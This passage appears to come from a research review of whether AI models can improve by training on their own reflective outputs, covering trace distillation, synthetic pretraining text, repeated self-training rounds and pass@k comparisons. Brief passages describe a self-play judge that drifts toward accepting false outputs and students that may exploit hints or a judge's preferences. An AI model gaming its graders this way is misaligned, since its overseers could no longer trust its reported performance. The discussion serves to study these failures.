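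Patel's program solved 71% of these puzzles by trying possibilities and backtracking when they led to contradictions. The trained model solved between 1% and 7%, across eleven designs for the traces and further attempts with reinforcement learning and self-training. The calculations in its traces were right on 97–100% of lines, but its decisions to keep or reject a possibility were right only 16–57% of the time. In one trace, the model needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched.

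The model had learned what an elimination step looks like, but not how to make the decision it requires. Each puzzle assigns digits to symbols at random, so experience with other puzzles doesn't help the model choose which guess to try first. The program finds the right guess only by following the wrong ones until they lead to contradictions. When Patel revealed the symbol code, the model could work forward from what it knew, and its accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%, though revealing only half the code barely helped.

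Patel trained only a small add-on equal to about 2.7% of the model's weights, and the model could write at most 7,680 tokens, so full retraining or longer traces might help. Three models of other designs did no better with the same traces.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports a similar failure when the model itself takes part in the search. Networks with only about 680,000 parameters worked inside a search program on bracket-matching problems and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Students of the same size then trained on the search traces. Those that started from scratch did much worse than the original network did without search, and those that started from the original network couldn't match what it achieved with search. Because the networks were so small, the result shows that training on search traces can fall short of search itself,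 but not how large the gap would be in a modern model.

Models can learn from the results of some searches. AlphaGo Zero's network improved because similar patterns recur across Go positions, so the result of one search helps with the next position. In another of Patel's tasks, finding a rule that transforms strings of eight bits, training the model on its own successful searches raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8%. Training on traces written by hand that skipped the search had reduced it to about 5%. The winning team in the competition that supplied the cryptarithms had its model memorise 4,205 candidate patterns and check them against each puzzle, which replaced most of the search with recall.

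Training a model on a discovery doesn't necessarily teach it how to make discoveries. A model that finds a proof after days of searching can train on the finished proof, which goes straight from premises to conclusion. The next model may then know the proof and reuse its ideas but be no better at searching for new proofs.

### Separating learned skill from learned style

A model that trains on better outputs may learn only their style. The risk is greater when a teacher sees the answer, because it then has little need to explore or check. In *RLCSD* (2026), seeing a correct solution to a mathematical problem changed the teacher's log-probabilities by an average of 0.263 on style and formatting words, but by only 0.083 on numbers and mathematical symbols. The student's answers can then get shorter without getting more accurate, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *Rethinking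 Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a more serious effect, in which models that reason at length checked and corrected themselves less. A loop built on reflection could therefore make the model reflect less.

One way to isolate the useful part is to show the teacher wrong solutions as well as a right one. Both kinds make the teacher's style more direct, but only the right one should consistently lead it to favour correct steps. *RLCSD* subtracts the effect of the wrong solutions from that of the right one and trains on the difference, which removes much of the shared change in style.

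Researchers can also search the student's writing for signs of the hint. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counted words such as "hint" and "secret". These words became more common in training traces but not in tests where the student had no hint. This is mildly reassuring, although a word count would miss a student that had memorised the answers without using such words.

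Resemblance to the teacher is weak evidence of skill. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on its work. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but it shared nearly as many of the teacher's patterns of tool use in failed attempts (19.3%) as in successful ones (20.4%). The frequency of words such as "wait" and "mistake" is also weak evidence. These words became five to seven times as frequent while R1-Zero was improving, but a model can learn to write "wait" without reconsidering anything. DeepSeek warned that R1's vivid, first-person reasoning mostly reflects the company's design choices.

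Patel's line-by-line check is more informative because it tests whether each decision follows from the evidence beside it. A model that has learned only the form of checking will fail this test even when its trace looks careful. The test requires a task where a program can determine the right decision, so it works better for arithmetic than for history.

Developers also need to test whether training on reflective outputs has improved the model's quick answers. They can give the old and new models the same unfamiliar problems without hints, first with a small token limit and then with a large one. If the new model does better only under the large limit, training has improved its reflection but not its quick answers.

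## Writing a new pretraining corpus

Finetuning adjusts a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Cotton-Barratt's more ambitious option was to put reflective outputs into the pretraining corpus, either in place of human writing or mixed with it.

### Why the corpus might matter more

*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), argues that pretraining limits what later training can achieve. In one supporting experiment, finetuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, about half of which gave wrong answers, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. So few examples, with so many errors, can't teach much mathematics, so Yang concludes that the ability was already in the weights and finetuning only brought it out.

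This is a good reason to work on pretraining, but later training on more examples still helped a great deal. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek finetuned on 800,000 samples scored 72.6% on the same exam.

Pretraining also covers far more subjects than any finetuning set, and better text could improve what a model learns about all of them. But developers would need an enormous amount of it. The mathematical samples used to finetune DeepSeek-R1 came to about 2.4 billion tokens. The Nemotron-CC corpus contains two trillion rephrased tokens (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*), more than 800 times as many.

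Most of this text is also hard to check. An article about medieval markets may contain dozens of claims that no program can test, and people can read only a tiny sample of a corpus this large.

### How the methods change a passage

Suppose a corpus contains an online post by a hiker who is puzzled that pasta is taking so long to cook. This invented example shows what four methods might do with the post.

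| Method | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| None (original post) | Hut's at 3000 m. Water boils at 90 up there so the pasta took ages. Next time I'll turn the stove right up. |
| Rephrasing | The hut stands at 3,000 metres, where water boils at 90°C, so pasta cooks slowly. The writer plans to use a stronger flame next time. |
| Connecting it with a pressure-cooker manual | Pasta cooked slowly at the hut because water boils at 90°C there. A pressure cooker raises the pressure, so the water gets hotter before it boils. |
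| Adding the unwritten reasoning | Water boils at 90 up there so the pasta took ages. [Boiling water stays at its boiling point, so a stronger flame would only boil it away faster.] Next time I'll turn the stove right up. |
| Rewriting the ending during pretraining | Water boils at 90 up there so the pasta took ages. Next time I'll bring a pressure cooker. |

The rephrased version is easier to read but keeps the hiker's mistake. The other three each add an inference or a correction to what the post said. Nobody can compare every passage this way in a real corpus, so researchers have to infer what the new text adds by evaluating the models trained on it.

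### Rephrasing

Rephrasing keeps a document's content and changes its presentation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common methods, which are rewriting web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English and turning them into questions and answers. Developers often want the rewriter to add nothing. *RePro* (2025), for example, trains a rewriter with rewards for improving quality while preserving the original's meaning, structure and length.

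The new text is often shorter than the original. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), documents rewritten as Wikipedia articles average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 in the source corpus. Developers can rewrite each document several times to get more text.

Rephrasing can make poor text much more useful. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model, took 83.93 billion tokens that a filter had rated low in educational value and had Qwen3-8B rewrite them as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the resulting 73.33 billion tokens performed about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with.

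If a rewriter's own reasoning enriches the text beyond its wording, a more capable rewriter should produce a better student. Niklaus and colleagues tested this with five sizes of Gemma 3, which turned web pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions. They trained students from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

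| Student's parameters | 270M rewriter | 1B rewriter | 4B rewriter | 12B rewriter | 27B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Rewriters larger than 1 billion parameters gave no consistent benefit. The format of the rewritten text mattered more. The 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 15.31 with word problems and 14.83 with tables, but 13.14 with plain Wikipedia-style paraphrases, below the 13.77 it scored with DCLM, a good human-written web corpus.

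The one partial exception was a prompt that told the rewriter to reason and plan before writing, which is the closest of these methods to reflection. Its score rose from 13.72 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 14.58 with the 4-billion-parameter one, but this was still below the score for word problems written by the smaller rewriter.

Variety seems to have mattered more than even correct working. Qwen 3 included a problem and a solution in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions in only 68%. Students trained on SmolLM2's text still did better, probably because Qwen 3's outputs were so alike, with 115 of them starting with the same words.

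Most of the gain from rephrasing appears to come from clearer and more varied presentation. But these student models were small and trained briefly, and harder tests might show a benefit from better rewriters that these benchmarks missed. Some of the gain may also come from the rephrased text resembling the tests. Rephrasing text as tables followed by a question and answer raised the score on SQuAD v2, a test of questions about short passages, by 18.72 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66.

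### Mixing human and synthetic text

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic text from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat the DCLM baseline of about 13.8, and the average score peaked at 16.8 when 60–80% of the tokens were synthetic. Removing human text altogether made little difference for models trained on word problems, which scored 15.20 without it and 15.31 with an equal mixture. For tutorials, removing it lowered the score from 14.30 to 12.32. Human text mainly improved performance on tests of everyday language and common sense.

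These results favour extending the corpus over replacing it. Human text also protects against model collapse, although one round of training can't show how much protection a long series of rounds would need.

### Connecting the facts in a few sources

Rephrasing a small collection of documents soon stops helping. Yang studied a different method, *synthetic continued pretraining*, in which a model writes a large and varied corpus about a small set of sources and a pretrained model then continues training on it. The sources were 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens.

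A program called EntiGraph prompts a model to list the important people, places and ideas in each document. It then picks pairs and triplets from the list and prompts the model to explain how they relate in that document. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triplets, so even a short document can yield a lot of text.

GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way. Llama 3 8B was trained on them and then tested on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the source documents, without access to the documents. Training raised its accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%, with about the same gain each time the amount of synthetic text doubled. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered accuracy, and training on repeated paraphrases of them raised it much more slowly.

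The gain might have come from GPT-4 Turbo's greater knowledge, so Yang repeated the experiment with a corpus written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the student. Accuracy was lower at each corpus size but grew at the same rate up to 334 million tokens. This suggests that the method works without copying a stronger model.

EntiGraph adds no knowledge from outside the sources. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on the originals may learn both links but never connect A to C. EntiGraph writes the connection down. Yang's simplified model gives the share of relations known after the program has written t texts:

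p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of relations that the sources state directly, and C is the share that following chains of stated links can add. The pairs of entities fall into groups, where μ(k) is the size of group k and a_k is the chance that one new text teaches a pair in that group. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and the total approaches p + C, a limit that more writing can't raise. In a large source where each entity has two stated links on average, chains connect about 63% of all pairs.

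The new text therefore contains some thinking, because drawing out a connection is an inference. Yang's questions don't show whether the student learns to make such inferences itself, because they test knowledge of the sources. Letting the original Llama model look up relevant passages raised its accuracy on these questions to 60.35%, more than the training did. A test for better thinking would check whether the trained model connects facts in new documents more reliably than the original model does.

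A corpus written this way is also hard to check. Yang's team labelled 150 sentences by hand. About half were subjective, and the sources supported 94.4% of the rest. That is good for generated text, but if the average sentence has 25 tokens, the corpus would still contain nearly half a million factual sentences that the sources don't support.

### A corpus written without a stronger model

In a second set of experiments, Yang asked whether a model could improve pretraining without a teacher. The method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, starts by pretraining a model and finding pairs of related documents in its corpus. The same model then learns to write one document in each pair given the other. Finally, it writes new documents related to ones throughout the corpus, and a new model trains from scratch on both the human and synthetic text.

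For example, given a guide to San Diego's coffee houses, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and a piece comparing the city's coffee culture with New York's. These provide different material on related subjects, though they don't improve on the guide's reasoning. With this extra material, the next model doesn't have to train on the same documents as many times.

Yang compared this method with repeating the human text and with using much more human text, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions.

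| Model and training length | Human text, repeated | Human and synthetic text | Much more human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | 49.98% | 53.20% |
| 3B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | 56.19% | 57.08% |
| 6B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29% | 59.61% | 60.55% |

Synthetic text produced 42% to 58% of the improvement that came from much more human text. The larger model could also use more synthetic text. After testing different mixtures, Yang included 125 billion synthetic tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model in the trillion-token run and 250 billion for the 6-billion-parameter model.

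The results are weaker on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On a set of web pages, synthetic text achieved about half the improvement of extra human text in the shortest run, but only 17% and 29% in the two longer ones. Yang regards perplexity as the more fundamental measure. The experiments show that a model can get more out of a fixed corpus without outside help, but they cover only one round and don't show synthetic text surpassing new human text.

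### Adding the unwritten reasoning

Most writing leaves out the thinking behind it. A textbook may give two lines of a derivation without explaining how one leads to the other, and a model trained on the book learns to predict the second line without the missing steps. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., 2026) describes a way for models to fill these gaps.

Researchers at Meta had GPT-OSS-120B insert short thoughts into web pages and mathematical text while leaving the original words in place. They then continued training Llama-3-8B on the expanded text. In a later reinforcement learning stage, Llama-3-8B read the start of a passage, wrote its own thought and predicted what came next. GPT-OSS-120B rewarded it when the prediction matched the real continuation closely enough.

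This gives ordinary prose something like an answer key, because a person has already written the continuation. But it only rewards matching the original, so a better continuation that differed too much would get no reward.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science questions before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematical problems.

| Text used to continue training Llama-3-8B | Before final stage | After final stage |
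|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| 10.5 billion tokens of original text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| 10.5 billion tokens with added thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Added thoughts, then reinforcement learning on text | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Text with added thoughts was more than twice as useful as the same number of tokens of original text, even though the thoughts left less room for the original. Unlike rephrasing, this method adds steps missing from the text, and the results suggest that those steps matter.

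However, the original Llama model scored only 1.2% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so part of the gain probably came from learning to write answers in the expected form. GPT-OSS-120B was also much larger and had already learned to reason, so the gain was partly a transfer of its skill. On the stronger Qwen3-8B, training on either kind of text lowered scores, and reinforcement learning only returned them to roughly their starting level.

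Researchers could separate the effect of better thinking from that of a better format by comparing useful thoughts with irrelevant ones of the same length, and by having the student's own starting model write the thoughts. All the models in the table could write up to 4,096 tokens, so the gains may not extend to quick answers.

### Self-Improving Pretraining

Meta's other experiments use a finished model during pretraining. Self-Improving Pretraining adds to next-token prediction on a fixed text by having the model in training write continuations. The method splits each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens, and the model continues from the beginning. A finished model then scores several candidate continuations, which can include the original, a rewritten version and the attempts of the model in training. Training favours the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest.

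Unsafe beginnings stay in the data so that the model can learn to steer away from them. Early in training, the original or rewritten ending usually beats the model's own attempts, but those attempts win more often as the model improves.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The judge was a finetuned Llama 3.1 8B in the safety experiments and GPT-OSS-120B in the quality and factual accuracy experiments. In the main experiments, they trained an already pretrained model for 2,000 more steps, usually with 16 attempts at each continuation. The comparison model continued ordinary next-token training on the same kind of text.

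| Training goal and method | Continuations preferred to the original model's | Standard tests | Score for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, ordinary training | 49.0% | 46.8 | 49.4 (coherence) |
| Quality, new method | 86.3% | 50.8 | 87.9 |
| Factual accuracy, ordinary training | 49.0% | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| Factual accuracy, new method | 84.0% | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Safety, ordinary training | 54.5% | 47.9 | 75.5 |
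| Safety, new method | 73.6% | 49.1 | 91.1 |

The original model scored 47.6 on the standard tests, 42.3 on factual accuracy and 76.9 on safety. Meta's headline gains of 36.2% in factual accuracy and 18.5% in safety are relative improvements over the last two scores.

GPT-OSS-120B scored the continuations in every experiment, including those where it had also been the judge during training. A model could therefore have learned the judge's particular preferences, but two results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the gains. When the finetuned Llama model was the training judge instead, GPT-OSS-120B still preferred the trained model's continuations 72.1% of the time, compared with 84.3% in a matching run where it had been the judge itself. Scores on the standard tests, which have fixed answers, also improved by 3 to 4 points over ordinary training in the quality and factuality experiments.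 But the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 26.4% to 28.3%, and guessing gives 25%, so the model's continuations improved much more than its factual knowledge did.

The rewritten text contributed little to these gains. Only the safety experiments used a rewriter, which learned to copy safe endings exactly and replace unsafe ones, so it had no reason to improve the thinking in a passage. The best safety result used original endings and 16 attempts by the model, with no rewrites. Experiments that trained a model from scratch separate the effects more clearly:

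| Training from scratch | Continuations preferred to the original pretrained model's | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3% | 85.2 |
| Rewritten endings | 1.6% | 96.7 |
| The better of a rewrite and the model's own attempt | 32.4% | 97.5 |

Training on rewrites alone made the model safer but hardly better at writing. Quality improved much more when a judge chose between a rewrite and the model's own attempt. Without a judge, further training the pretrained model on its own attempts made it produce nonsense. Its continuations won only 2% of comparisons, though it scored 99.5 for safety because the nonsense was harmless.

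Tan and colleagues assume that the finished model would come from an earlier round of self-improvement, but their judges were much larger than the model they trained. To rule out simple copying, they point out that their safety-trained model outperformed the base Llama 3.1 8B. That comparison proves little, because the judge had extra instruction and safety training that the base model lacked. A more convincing test would use a judge no larger than the student, repeat the process with the student as the next judge, and score both rounds with tests that neither judge had influenced.

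### What developers have announced and documented

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan to have Grok, the model made by his company xAI, rewrite its own training corpus. This would go beyond rephrasing if Grok also corrected mistakes or added missing facts, but xAI would then need a way to tell which corrections were right. The announcement isn't evidence that xAI carried out the plan or that doing so improved a model. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, lists xAI and the developers of Kimi among organisations that have spent heavily on rephrased corpora.

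OpenAI has also said that it used model-generated data to train GPT-5, but it did not say how much this data contributed or whether the data came from long reflection.

The use of synthetic pretraining text in general is better documented. Niklaus and colleagues, citing technical reports, list Phi-4 and Qwen3 among recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. However, much of the synthetic text that developers use for pretraining is rephrased or produced by a stronger model.

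To test whether reflection makes a better corpus, a developer could have one model write two versions from the same sources, one quickly and one after long reasoning. Two identical student models would then train on the same number of tokens, each from a different version, and answer unfamiliar questions without reasoning first. If the student trained on the second version did better, the extra reasoning that went into its corpus would explain the benefit. None of these experiments includes that comparison.

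## What happens when the loop is repeated

Researchers have to repeat the loop to find out whether its gains stay constant, shrink or grow, the three cases of the recursion formula. They have done this mostly in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Some experiments use separate rounds of finetuning, while others use reinforcement learning, in which every training step is in effect a very small round.

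### Early loops

In STaR, or Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), a model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers and trained on the reasoning that reached the correct answer. When it failed, it was shown the answer and wrote a justification, which was also used for training. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that STaR finetuned the original model each time rather than the improved one, so only the data carried progress from one round to the next. ReST-EM (2023) dropped the justifications and instead sampled many solutions to each problem. On programming problems, most of its gain came in the first round.

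*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the model's own grades instead of an answer key. In each of three rounds, Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each request, graded them and was trained on pairs of better and worse ones. Both its answers and its grading improved. The final model beat Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. But a language model also judges that test, so some of the gain may come from similar grading preferences in the two models.

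### Four rounds of school mathematics

Costello and colleagues ran a very simple version of the loop and reported the model's score on 500 GSM8K questions after every round. In each round, the model answered each training problem ten times, and a program discarded solutions with the wrong final answer. The model then trained on 2,000 of the correct solutions, with at most one per problem. Each round's data replaced the previous round's, so later gains couldn't have come from a growing training set.

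| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, pass@1 | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, pass@20 | 76.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, pass@1 | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | – |
| Gemma2-9B, pass@20 | 88.4% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.2% | – |

The first round produced about two-thirds of the smaller model's total gain and more than 90% of the larger one's. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics, because the test accepted answers only in the expected format, and one round of training is enough to learn a format. The fourth round added 0.7 points, or three to four questions.

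The smaller model's error rate shrank by 18% in the first round, 7% in the second and 2% in each of the last two. It still got more than 40% of the questions wrong at the end, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the slowdown.

The same method gave small gains on CodeContests, a set of much harder programming problems. Gemma2-2B's pass@1 went from 0.90% to 1.14% in four rounds and Gemma2-9B's from 5.10% to 7.90% in three. With 50 attempts per problem, Gemma2-2B could solve 8 of the 140 problems at the start, 13 after the second round and 11 after the fourth.

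The loop is supposed to speed up because each round's training data comes from a better model than the last. Another comparison by Costello and colleagues bears on this assumption. They trained Gemma2-2B on solutions written by Gemma2-9B, which is far stronger at the task, and this made almost no difference compared with training it on its own solutions. With 2,000 examples, the student scored 54.0% using the larger model's solutions and 52.5% using its own. With 4,000, it scored 53.1% and 54.8%. School problems may be too simple for a stronger model to add much, since a correct solution takes only a few lines whichever model writes it. DeepSeek-R1's long traces on harder problems helped its students far more.

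### Problems that get harder

Costello and colleagues used the same training problems in every round, so the model gradually ran out of things to learn from them. Two other projects from 2025 changed what the model worked on.

Microsoft's rStar-Math repeated the loop for four rounds with small models, using a large set of math problems with known answers. Monte Carlo tree search built solutions step by step, with Python code in each step, and dropped steps whose code didn't run. Each round trained a new solver and a new evaluator of partial solutions, and the next search used both. That search could then solve training problems the previous one couldn't, which added harder examples to the data. DeepSeek had failed to get repeated gains from a similar search. Running the code may have helped rStar-Math, as may training the evaluator to rank steps against one another, which is easier than scoring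 each one accurately.

rStar-Math is not a pure case of a model teaching itself, though, because a much larger model wrote the data for the first round. Its best scores also came with the search still running, so they measure reflective outputs more than quick answers.

Progress followed a different curve when transformers taught themselves to add longer numbers. Researchers trained a small network to add short numbers, had it add slightly longer ones, included its answers in the training data and repeated the process. The network eventually added numbers far longer than any in its original data. In some of the experiments with filtered data, each round increased the length of the numbers it could add by more than the round before.

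The addition loop comes closer to compounding than any of the others, but addition is an unusually favourable task. The same procedure works for numbers of any length, so a network that has mostly learned to add ten-digit numbers needs only a small correction to add eleven-digit ones. The researchers also knew in advance which problems were slightly harder. Nobody has an equivalent way to order legal arguments or research questions so that each needs only a small extension of the methods that solved the last.

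### Models that write their own problems

A model could also supply the harder problems itself. In Absolute Zero, one model trains by proposing programming tasks and solving them. It gets no reward for proposing a task that it always or never solves, so the tasks should become harder as it improves. Training is continuous, so there are no separate rounds to compare.

R-Zero (2025) trains on mathematical questions without a program to supply the answers. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions for another copy, the solver. The challenger is rewarded most for questions on which the solver's answers are about evenly split, and the solver trains on its own majority answers. These questions are the most useful for training, but the majority answer is also least reliable on them. As the questions got harder each round, the share of majority answers that were correct fell.

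Training the model to check answers as well as write them can counter this. In one experiment, the accuracy of the model's own labels rose from 75% to 88% during training. But a trained judge can also drift. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a self-play study in which a model's judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their true accuracy, measured separately, didn't change. Judges from other model families accepted the same false answers.

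### Comparing models at large k

A model's score may rise only because it more often gives correct answers that it could already produce before training. Researchers check this by comparing the trained model's pass@k with the starting model's at a large k.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The starting model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems on any attempt and no chance on the rest. After training, the model has a 70% chance of solving each of 60 of those 80 problems and no chance on the others.

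| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 42.0% |
| 8 | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| 14 | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 79.9% | 60.0% |

The trained model is more than five times as good on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve 20 problems that the starting model could. If training had added new abilities without losing old ones, the trained model would stay ahead at every number of attempts, k.

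Estimating pass@k from exactly k attempts gives noisy results, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct ones c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, pass@64 for that problem is about 44%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k increased, often at a k in the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others.

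| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept getting much better at the problems it trained on but barely improved on new ones. Meanwhile, the number of problems it could solve at all fell in both sets.

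These figures also give a value for *a* in the recursion formula. Best of 256 with a perfect verifier would raise the starting model's score on new problems from 10.2% to 69.1%, a gain of 58.9 points. After 450 steps, the same amplification adds only 35.6 points. Most of the decline comes from better first attempts, which is the purpose of distillation, but about 5 points come from a lower best-of-256 score. A loop that continued from this model would find successful attempts to train on for fewer problems than one that started from the original model.

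The main objection to this test is that a model can get right answers by luck. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A starting model with more varied answers benefits most from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. Among about 50 coding problems, one trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 23, including 19 of those 20.

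By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its starting model at every k tested. So training can give a model new methods, but in these experiments the methods came from another model.

### The reply from prolonged reinforcement learning

ProRL (2025) argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. To keep its answers varied, they limited how far it could move from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a newer version. They reported higher pass@k across the whole range, and successes on problems that the starting model never solved. These included graph-colouring puzzles (in which linked points must have different colours) that were larger than any in training.

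*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ProRL models against their starting model on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The later version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model did. Chance could put a rarely solved question in either group, but it should do so about equally often, and the difference between 48 and 175 is much too large for chance to explain.

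ProRL's effect varied from task to task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles with 20 points, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with the original's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the original scored 40%.

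The count of losses probably overstates the damage. The starting model came out ahead on two tasks where the answer, a total number of legs or a family relationship, is easy to hit by chance in a thousand attempts. ProRL kept its lead on graph colouring, a grid puzzle and a planning problem, whose answers are too long to guess. Comparing the models only on tasks like these would be a fairer test of ProRL.

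ProRL is therefore reasonable evidence that long training can expand the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks, but not that these gains compound, because the new successes were few and nothing indicates that they made later ones easier. Wu and colleagues also saw coverage on two mathematical tests rise partway through training and end below where it started. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims to have gone beyond the starting model's abilities, by controlling the order of the training problems.

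### A small loop with an exact verifier

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, designed an experiment to separate the two outcomes. The task comes from spreadsheets. The model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as shortening a full name to its initials, and writes a small program that must also work on examples it hasn't seen. A computer can create such tasks with little computation by writing a random program and running it on sample text, and it can check any answer exactly. No larger model takes part, so any gains can't come from copying a teacher.

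The model was Qwen3-4B, compressed to fit on one graphics card. Strozzi first trained it to write these programs, then put the resulting starting model through two rounds of self-training. In each round, the model attempted new tasks and trained only on its own programs that the checker had confirmed. Strozzi tested it on 200 easy tasks and 200 harder ones, which could combine four operations, while the original training had used at most three.

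In the first complete run, the gain on hard tasks appeared to grow, from 3.2 points in the first round to 3.9 in the second, a possible sign of compounding. Strozzi then repeated the self-training to get four independent runs. On average, the gain in pass@8 shrank between rounds, from 7.2 to 1.9 points on easy tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 points on hard ones.

The comparison at larger k gave the same answer as Yue and colleagues' experiments.

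| Model | Easy tasks, 8 attempts | Easy tasks, 64 attempts | Hard tasks, 8 attempts | Hard tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the starting model outperformed the trained models in all four runs, on both sets, even though the training data had become more varied. The number of different correct programs per solved task had risen from 2.79 to 4.05. Training on more varied data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs will be varied.

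Strozzi also tested a learned critic, which chose among programs that fitted both visible examples. When those programs disagreed on the hidden examples, the critic picked a right one 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for a simple choice. But as the model improved, its programs disagreed less often. Training had already captured part of the gain that amplification could offer, so the critic could add less.

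The starting model at first seemed unable to do some types of task, because it solved none of the three to five examples in the test. When tested on more examples, it solved 5–38% of them. Strozzi argues that a rise from zero doesn't prove a new ability until someone has properly measured the starting score, and criticizes ProRL on these grounds. The criticism is weaker for ProRL because Wu and colleagues gave ProRL's starting model thousands of attempts.

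The experiment is careful but narrow. It covered one small model, one artificial language and two rounds, and trained only an add-on equal to about 0.8% of the weights. Strozzi kept the method the same in both rounds, so a loop that moved on to harder tasks might do better. The exact checker may even have contributed to the result. It rewards only correct programs that the model already finds, and nothing in the loop encourages the model to look for other kinds.

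### Rise and collapse

In some experiments, repeating the loop makes the model worse. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming, with a reward of 1 if a program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. In one 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by the end, although the problems and the reward stayed the same.

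This failure differs from gaming because the score Lin's model was trained to raise fell. This kind of collapse can happen even when the rewards are correct.

The 200-step curve comes from a single run, but Lin also chained ten training campaigns of 20 steps each, with several runs per method. Scores typically peaked during a campaign and dropped before it ended.

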